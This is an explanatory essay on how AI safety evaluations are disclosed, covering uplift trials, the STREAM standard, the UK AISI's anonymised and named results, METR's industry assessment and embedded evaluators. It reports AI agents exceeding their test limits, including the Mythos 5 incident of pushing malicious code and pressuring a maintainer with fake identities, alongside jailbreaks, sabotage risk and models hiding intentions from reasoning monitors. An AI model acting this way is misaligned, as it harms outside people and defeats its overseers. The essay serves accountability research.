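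Independent researchers have published much fuller results on the same subject. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with language models or with the internet alone. In a real laboratory, the participants attempted five tasks chosen to resemble stages in producing a virus.

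Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. Those percentages represent four or five people in each group, so the difference means nothing by itself. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Mid-2025 models therefore didn't turn novices into competent virologists, but the trial doesn't rule out a sizeable benefit or show what the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

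The trial is good evidence that researchers can publish this kind of result without telling an attacker how to carry out the work. Readers learn the number of participants, the comparison group, the success rates and the uncertainty. Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance and had independent judges assess the outcomes, so they could not quietly switch to a more convenient measure afterwards.

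The researchers had an advantage over a developer because they were comparing AI with no AI and had no product to clear for release. A finding of little uplift is also safer to publish than a finding of large uplift. If AI had tripled the success rate, attackers would have learned from the same table that the models were worth using, though the public would also have had more need to know.

### The STREAM reporting standard

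McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* to settle in advance what a developer should disclose, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The paper contains 28 criteria for reporting knowledge tests on chemistry and biology, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each.

Under the criteria, a developer should describe the kind of attacker it has in mind and the kind of help that would worry it. It should state how many questions the test had, who wrote the answers, how grading worked, which model version was tested, and which safeguards were on. It should report uncertainty and compare the model's score with a human score. Finally, it should explain what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, how long its staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone involved disagreed.

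McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In their invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. A higher score means only that the model needs more testing, not that it is dangerous. Mowshowitz found something close to this missing from the Mythos 5.2 verdict.

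The standard allows two ways of handling hazardous details. A developer can black out the dangerous parts of a sample question as long as readers can still see how hard the task is. McCaslin and colleagues give an example that hides the pathogen and laboratory steps but shows the length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty ranking. If even that is too risky, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report without losing points for the omission. This requires only one trusted reader, rather than the long list of recipients that nobody could organise for the bird-flu papers.

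STREAM grades only the reporting, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, or even that the test was good. The first version applies to knowledge tests and gives only brief guidance on uplift trials. Anthropic's recent CB-2 verdicts depend heavily on expert probing and timed exercises, so a system card could follow STREAM closely and still give little detail about the evidence that decided the verdict.

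### Dividing one invented finding

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells a model called Larkfield 4 and assures the public that the model's safeguards prevent it from helping with weapons. An outside evaluator runs 40 sessions in which an untrained person asks about one stage of making a weapon. In 14 of them, the model gives advice that experts judge useful. The evaluator tells Larkfield on March 3. Larkfield changes its safeguards, and on April 20 the evaluator repeats the test and gets useful advice in 2 of 40 sessions.

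| Part of the finding | Danger if published | Value for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator tested a model | Almost none | Small, but lets people ask for the result |
| The model was Larkfield 4 | Small, unless the topic is also public | High: customers and officials know whom to question |
| The safeguards failed, contrary to Larkfield's assurance | Some before the fix, less afterwards | High: exposes a false public claim |
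| 14 failures in 40 sessions, then 2 in 40 | Moderate: indicates how many attempts an attacker needs | High: shows whether the fix worked |
| The weapon and the stage | High: points an attacker to a promising route | Low for the public, high for an expert reviewer |
| The transcripts | Very high | High, but only for readers able to judge them |
| The wording that got past the safeguards | Very high | Low for the public, high for Larkfield's engineers |
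| The number of sessions and the grading rules | Almost none | High: lets readers judge how solid the result is |
| The dates of the warning and the second test | Almost none | High: shows how quickly Larkfield acted |

The failure rate is the hardest detail to classify as public or secret. If attempts are independent, an attacker facing a failure rate of 14 in 40, or 35%, would succeed on about the third attempt on average. At 2 in 40, or 5%, the average rises to 20 attempts, but an attacker who made 20 attempts would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The lower rate sounds reassuring to a customer but could encourage a patient attacker. The evaluator might publish only that failures had become much rarer, and give the exact rates to a government institute.

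The company's name and the topic are most dangerous when published together, so the evaluator should publish the name and withhold the topic. The name is usually more useful to the public.

Before April 20, the evaluator could publish a notice with Larkfield's name and the date of the report. After that date, it could add the verdict, the broken assurance and the improvement. The topic and the transcripts might have to stay secret permanently. The institute that holds them could state publicly that it had read the full record and agreed with the verdict.

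### How much more developers could publish

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Anthropic has also warned that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Such attackers could learn from a document that seems harmless to other readers. A list of the topics a developer tests shows what its experts consider important, and a topic missing from the list may be one that the developer's filters don't cover. Failure rates by topic would show attackers where the safeguards fail most often.

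Some outsiders do publish named results. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports how often models from ten developers refuse hazardous biology questions and how often they answer harmless ones, using 542 prompts in three broad risk tiers. Repeated testing can reveal changes that a system card, written at launch, would miss. For example, in early November the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. The published rates could steer an attacker towards the most permissive model, but anyone can learn roughly the same thing by asking the models a few questions, and the broad tiers reveal little. Named refusal rates probably do more good than harm, though they measure only a model's willingness to help, not how useful its help would be.

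Secrecy has also done harm outside AI. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it. An AI developer could similarly misuse the secrecy around a weapons verdict to obscure worrying results.

Many facts that would help readers judge a verdict are of no use to an attacker, including the number of experts, the spread of their ratings, the result that would have changed the verdict and any disagreement among staff. Anthropic already publishes individual experts' ratings, so it evidently considers some of this information safe to publish. A developer that keeps the rest secret needs a reason other than public danger.

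Readers who can't see the hidden details still need someone to check them. METR did this for a different risk when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave METR non-public material, and METR concluded in its original review that the report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. A biosecurity expert with similar access could test a CB-2 verdict without publishing hazardous details. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web reported that the trust had not yet asked for one.

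## Results published without company names: the UK AI Security Institute and METR's 2026 industry report

When Anthropic announces that a model has not crossed its threshold for biological weapons, readers know which model it means. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has sometimes published scores for dangerous abilities without naming the companies whose models it tested. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) named the four companies assessed, but METR let the companies remove their names from particular facts.

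AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It isn't a regulator and doesn't decide whether a company may release a model. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) said AISI would keep its methods confidential, because people who knew them could manipulate the tests, and would publish only "a select portion" of its results. AISI planned to restrict proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. "Sensitive" is broad enough to cover a company's name.

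### Five models with colours for names

In May 2024 AISI published its first technical results, on five language models already in public use. It called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers didn't know the models' names or whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

Some of the tests were security puzzles in which a model had to find hidden text. The best models solved more than half of the 83 puzzles written for high-school students but struggled with those written for university students. Most of the models did about as well as human experts on more than 600 chemistry and biology questions. AISI also set software tasks that would take an engineer less than an hour. Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of these, and Green completed less than 10%.

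The safeguards did worst. AISI tried simple jailbreaks, which word a request so that a model answers something it was trained to refuse. All four models in the published jailbreak results answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. Green answered up to 28% of AISI's own harmful questions without a jailbreak.

The colours let a reader follow one model from test to test. Green was slightly weaker than the experts in science, poor at software, and the most likely to answer harmful questions. A business that had built a product on Green would have wanted to know this, but couldn't tell from the results which model Green was. AISI sent each developer detailed findings about its own model, so Green's developer, much like the Wisconsin hospitals that received a private report, knew about a fault that its customers couldn't connect with its name.

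### The pooled report of December 2025

By late 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. AISI decided to publish more because models were improving so fast that the public needed evidence about them.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pooled the results and in most places dropped even the code names. Many of the charts have a line that rises only when a new model beats the previous best score. AISI said it wanted to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". It added, "We do not label specific models or companies." AISI said it withheld the details of its high-risk tests for a different reason, to prevent misuse.

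Pooled results can still be informative. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of the cybersecurity tasks that AISI rated as suitable for an apprentice, and by late 2025 the best models completed half. People without scientific training who used AI to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan, compared with people who had only the internet. Withholding names makes a finding like this somewhat safer to publish, because an attacker learns that AI helps with the planning but not which product to use. The benefit is modest because the strongest models are few and well known.

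The results on safeguards show more clearly what readers lose when companies aren't named. AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. An expert took ten minutes to find one for a leading model, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one for another model, released six months later and called only Model B, took more than seven hours and a new method. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while others resisted attack for many hours.

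A hospital choosing an AI supplier could learn from this that suppliers differ enormously, but not which ones to avoid. The UK government's press release about the results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also said that protection "still varies across companies" without naming any of them.

The pooled results are more useful to a legislator than to a buyer. AISI found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and attributed the differences mostly to the effort developers put into their defences. Even without company names, this is a reason to consider a minimum standard for everyone. But a legislator who wanted to question the company with the weakest safeguards wouldn't know which one it was, and no outsider could check a year later whether that company had improved.

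Naming the weakest system would have told attackers little that they couldn't learn by trying a publicly known trick on each major model. The same is true of SecureBio's named refusal rates. This weakens an argument AISI could have made for withholding names, that attackers would go straight to the weakest system.

According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's findings inform its day-to-day dealings with AI companies and national-security agencies, and developers use them to strengthen their safeguards. This may well be true, but outsiders can't test it using the published figures, which don't let them match a weakness with a later fix.

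### Models that governments have named

AISI has never had a general rule against naming companies. It tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release, working with its American counterpart, and published named evaluations of both in late 2024, according to its list of posts. In November 2025, three weeks before the anonymous trends report, it described tests of three named Claude models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In 2026 it published named evaluations of the cyberattack skills of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

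Both governments have also named Chinese models. In 2025 the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so a government can run them without asking the company.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, with named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 70 cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

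AISI had declined to make this kind of product comparison in December, and it included details that an attacker might find useful. A long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

The two governments then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the newest leading models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it still beat GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks. The governments published their assessment when Moonshot was about to release the weights, after which no one could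 add a safeguard to every copy.

### The Claude Mythos 5 incident

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. An AI agent that was supposed to be attacking a simulated network had gone onto the real internet. It had proposed malicious code to an open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

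A week later, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) named the models responsible. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken the other two. AISI also admitted that it had allowed the agents onto the internet, had no live monitoring designed for the test, and in some runs had given the agents faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

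Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%). These rates are a poor basis for ranking the two companies' products because the runs weren't independent. One Mythos 5 agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so a single bad run may have led to several others.

AISI could hardly have kept the matter anonymous. The agent had left public traces on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and AISI had to tell GitHub and the people affected. AISI also had to explain a failure of its own, which would have been difficult without saying what it had been testing.

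On October 23, AISI (2026) published a second investigation, into why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report behind AISI's account. Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

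The testers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5. Someone who remembers only the name in the headlines could easily think the problem was Anthropic's alone. But naming the company also lets outsiders see where the tester and the developer disagree. Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that AISI and Anthropic differ over whether this was due to better training or to the models realising they were being tested. In a pooled report, neither side would have had to defend its interpretation in public.

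Publicity of this kind may also hurt a developer less than news that its product misclassifies a third of darker-skinned women, because a model that can plan a cyberattack is impressive as well as alarming. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the companies' new tools were. There's no sign that AISI's incident was staged.

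### Why some results are anonymous

| Results published | Models tested | Named? | How AISI got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five models in public use | No | Attacks used ordinary API requests |
| November and December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Yes | Before release, from the developers |
| December 2025 | More than 30, pooled | No | API access, sometimes before release |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Yes | Open weights |
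| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | As a trusted partner, with some safeguards switched off |

The danger of its findings does not decide whether AISI names the models it tests. In 2024 it withheld the names of models that struggled with puzzles for university students, and two years later it named models that could carry out long stretches of a cyberattack.

The terms of access explain more of the anonymity. AISI has tested models in cooperation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observed in 2024 that this testing was voluntary and that companies could therefore refuse it. A tester that embarrasses a company may not get early access to that company's next model. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this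 leverage, because anyone can download the weights.

But AISI has also named models that it could test only with the developer's help, such as o1. It probably didn't need anyone's permission for at least the jailbreak tests in 2024, since it ran them through the same API that customers use. Outsiders would need to read the agreements to know whether a company asked for anonymity or AISI offered it.

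Whether AISI names companies seems to depend mostly on whether the results would rank those that cooperate with it. A report on a single model doesn't do this. The July 2026 comparison evaluated Chinese models and used older American models mainly as a baseline. The August report on the Mythos 5 incident did compare one cooperating company's model with another's, but part of that story was already public. This is an inference from a small number of publications, and AISI has also been naming models more often over time, which could explain some of the pattern.

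If the inference is right, AISI leaves out the results most likely to change what companies do. Raji and Buolamwini thought that Gender Shades worked partly because it put rivals in the same table. AISI has the data for such a table on safeguards, but it has told each developer how its own model did without publishing a comparison that names the companies.

### How METR assessed four companies at once

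METR set out in late 2025 to judge whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" posed a serious near-term risk, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Ranking the companies was never the aim. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part, and METR examined how they used AI agents internally between February 16 and March 16, 2026. The work went as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them.
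2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote one public report covering all four.
5. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft. It didn't ask for their approval, but it made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started operating on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have continued against a determined effort to stop them.

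The companies could keep their evidence out of the public report, but they had no right to approve the report itself, so they did not control its conclusions. If a company tells METR that its monitoring system missed 30% of the bad behaviour in a test, but refuses to let METR publish the figure, METR can still write that monitoring in the industry is unreliable. Readers then get an honest conclusion without some of the evidence for it, and have to take METR's word that this evidence exists.

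### What METR conceded

Outsiders learned most of what they know about this arrangement's weaknesses from METR, which wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and listed the reasons.

Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR marked a removal only when it judged the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgement subjective. In its redaction statement, METR says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing else important to those conclusions. This assurance is useful, but METR did not mark the removal of some interesting details that supported the main claims.

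Anonymised facts have a different effect in METR's report than in AISI's pooled results, because readers know that METR's report covers only four companies. An unflattering fact about "one company" makes readers slightly more doubtful of all four. The three companies it doesn't describe might press the fourth to do better, if they can work out which it is, or they might all prefer that METR leave the fact out.

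METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried to avoid inviting striking comparisons between the companies on ability or safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. This last admission is milder than it sounds, because any careful auditor would drop a claim it couldn't defend. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back may start to judge unflattering claims more strictly than flattering ones.

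A reader commenting under METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR's general funding comes from donations rather than from the companies, but the companies do give it access to models and free use of them, and access is harder to replace than money for this sort of work.

### Leaving without anyone knowing

METR's most serious concession was to let each company withdraw silently until the company approved the use of its non-public information. Approval came after the private reports, so a company could apparently read METR's findings before deciding whether to stay.

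Imagine that six companies join an assessment and the evaluator counts the serious safety failures at each.

| Company | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

The average for all six companies is 24 ÷ 6 = 4. Companies E and F read their private reports and leave. The evaluator publishes accurate results for the other four, whose average is 8 ÷ 4 = 2. The industry now looks twice as safe to readers as it did to the evaluator, although every published figure is correct and no one has redacted anything. If the exits were public, readers still wouldn't know the true average, but they would know that a third of the companies were missing and could guess why.

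There is no evidence that any company left METR's pilot, but the published report would look the same if one had. The option to leave unnoticed could matter even if no company used it, because it gives companies a strong position in any argument over what the evaluator may publish.

An honest evaluator provides some protection. METR would still know what it had seen at a company that left, and could decline to make a reassuring statement about the whole industry if it knew the statement was false. But readers would have to rely on METR for this too.

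Letting companies leave silently can also be unfair to those that did nothing wrong. METR's website lists Amazon, along with the four participants, among the companies it has worked with on pilot risk assessments. The list doesn't show which company joined which pilot, so it isn't evidence that Amazon left this one. A public list of every company that started this pilot would have shown whether Amazon was ever in it.

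Such a list might also have put companies off joining. A company that agrees to an assessment doesn't know what the evaluator will find, and a public exit would look like an admission of bad findings. A compromise would be to publish only how many companies began and how many finished. With so few leading developers, people would soon be guessing at names, but they would at least know that some companies' results were missing.

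### METR's defence

METR stands by its conclusions and considers the pilot an excellent step forward. Comparison with its earlier work supports that view. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. Under some later agreements, it had to submit certain reports to the company for approval. In 2026, four competitors showed METR their best internal models and let it publish a judgement that none of them could veto.

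METR writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it make a statement about the limits of the risk without the caveats its previous projects needed. It calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. The assessment also covered how the companies were using their models internally, which a test timed to a product launch can easily miss.

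These are good reasons to prefer the pilot to what came before, but they don't answer the objection about silent exit, because better access to the companies that stayed gives readers no information about any that left. METR seems to accept that the terms should be improved. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

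## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI: who decides what is redacted

The four companies in METR's industry report could remove non-public information about themselves, and METR marked a removal only when it judged the missing information highly relevant. METR had already tried a stricter method with one company in October 2025, when it read an Anthropic safety report with and without the passages Anthropic meant to withhold and said publicly whether they mattered. By late 2026, METR staff were working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to admit four outside groups. An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, though some of these groups got much less access.

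### Two versions of a sabotage report

In summer 2025 Anthropic assessed whether its models Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 might commit sabotage, which means acting on their own, against their developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, poison a future model's training data or hide a weakness in the company's code. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It gave METR the full report and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions.

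METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the kind of information Anthropic redacted and whether METR accepted its reasons. It also assesses whether the redactions fairly balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether any of the redacted material was relevant to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had removed fairly little. The redactions covered how it filters training data and trains its models, how one generation of models differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred and cited misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons. METR agreed that at least one of these reasons applied to every redaction, and thought rivals could plausibly benefit from the details.

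One set of redactions did matter because it covered evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than the model before it. Anthropic's case rested partly on Opus 4 being too unreliable for complicated sabotage, which would be harder to believe if the jump in capability were large. The redacted evidence included an estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR agreed that the figure should stay secret but asked Anthropic to tell readers what sort of evidence it had removed, and Anthropic did so. Readers of the public version therefore know that the estimate exists and that METR saw it, but they have to rely on METR's assessment, and METR had to rely on Anthropic because it could not directly verify the estimate.

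METR also uncovered a mistake through its private access. Early in the review, it sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, but it published the questions and an account of this correction. It had also hoped to compare the answers with what employees believed, but managed to interview only one before publication.

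METR agreed that the risk was low. It counted 17 minor and six significant problems in an earlier draft and nine minor and three significant ones in the final version, so its private criticism had some effect even though it couldn't order changes. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication because of a non-disclosure agreement, but changed nothing. METR had what it called an informal understanding that Anthropic was checking for leaks, not approving the conclusions. Such an understanding gives an evaluator little protection when its findings are unfavorable, and METR's were mostly favorable.

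### How a redaction statement works

A redaction statement comes at the end of a negotiation. The evaluator drafts a report from private evidence, the developer marks what it wants removed, and the two may argue about those removals before the evaluator publishes what is left.

Evaluators help readers most by saying whether their conclusions depend on the missing material. After METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, replying for METR to a reader's question, listed what was missing from the public report: some wording about OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. None of it affected METR's conclusions, so readers could judge METR's argument from the public text. When an evaluator says that its conclusions do depend on missing material, readers can't check all the grounds for them but can still treat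 them as expert opinion.

Readers who are told that a conclusion depends on redacted evidence still can't tell whether that evidence supports it. Suppose an evaluator calls a company's monitoring "adequate" and adds that this judgement depends on a redacted detection rate. The rate could be 99%, which most readers would find reassuring, or 80%, which many would not call adequate.

A statement about redactions also covers only what someone cut from a text, not facts that were never in it. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which revisits Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the evaluators found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted them to comment on. The report's section on automated research nevertheless relied heavily on unpublished evidence that Anthropic had summarised, including internal tests of research ability and a survey of how staff used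 the models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reader told only that there were no redactions could easily have thought that all the evidence was public.

The developer also chooses much of what the evaluator sees. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. If Anthropic had withheld a score from METR, no redaction statement would have mentioned it. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording.

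A developer that can veto a report can also suppress the reviewers' statement about whether it interfered. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, stated that Anthropic had the right to block their review or redact any part of it, that it did neither, and that their conclusions did not change. There is no reason to doubt them, but readers see such a statement only when the company allows publication. The three reviewers, who worked for METR under an older agreement, expected later work to have different terms.

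### The September promises

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. Its August report explained the method in an appendix but left out the code and prompts METR had used to analyse the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought METR had still shared enough for a careful reader to interpret the incident about as well as Cotra could.

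The break-in increased pressure on developers to give outside evaluators access. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them access similar to an employee's.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control in private negotiations over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry proprietary information to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working inside another at the same time.

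Keeping a separate team of evaluators for each developer would prevent them from comparing companies. An evaluator who has seen two companies' monitoring systems knows what good monitoring looks like and can tell when a company has a poor excuse for a weak system. Few people have the skills for this work, so separate teams would also spread them thinly. But the fear of leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator who learns a valuable training method at one company can't forget it when they move to the next.

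Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. This overlap makes a promise of editorial independence harder to keep, because the evaluator may be free to write any conclusion but unable to give its reasons.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun working with employee-like access. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk assessments but kept a right to redact. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic supplied their equipment and workspace. The evaluators Anthropic named also include the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, which publishes the refusal rates for biology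 questions.

Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let outsiders read the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. This arrangement could have worked for weapons tests, where one trusted reader can stand in for the public. It is harder to accept for trade secrets, because the company decides what counts as a trade secret and gains from the secrecy.

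### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce are research groups that study, among other things, whether models deceive people. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

METR's first task was to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR could set its own priorities within that run and study copies of the model saved at different points in training. Earlier copies are useful because the finished model may hide misbehaviour that they showed openly.

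Goodfire's assignment looks less like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought the assignment resembled contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Such work can make a model safer, but it doesn't give the public an independent judgement of OpenAI.

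Apollo designed its assessment around claims. Instead of asking whether OpenAI's models are safe, it tests whether the evidence supports four statements:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control.
- Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

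If OpenAI withholds its internal logs, Apollo can report that it was unable to assess the third claim. A general verdict on safety could obscure the same omission by mentioning only limited access. A fixed list of claims, like a registered trial plan, lets readers see which results are missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot, in which six people were to work inside OpenAI for four months.

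Apollo also accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what employees tell it. Either OpenAI must formally confirm the information, or Apollo must establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two days. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish its findings. If it had no access to the logs, it could ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer said.

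Such a rule makes some sense, because an engineer may be wrong or repeating gossip, while a formal answer commits the company to a statement that someone can later check. But the rule also gives OpenAI control over an evaluator's most candid source.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo could freely question only employees OpenAI had approved in advance, and had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal chat. Von Arx valued interviews because employees point out what evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that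 it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Transluce explained in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access, due to start in early December, were not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish each request and OpenAI's answer. It takes no payment, and will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Such a standard lets readers compare the conditions of different assessments, which they now have to piece together from announcements.

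By early December Apollo was complaining publicly. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

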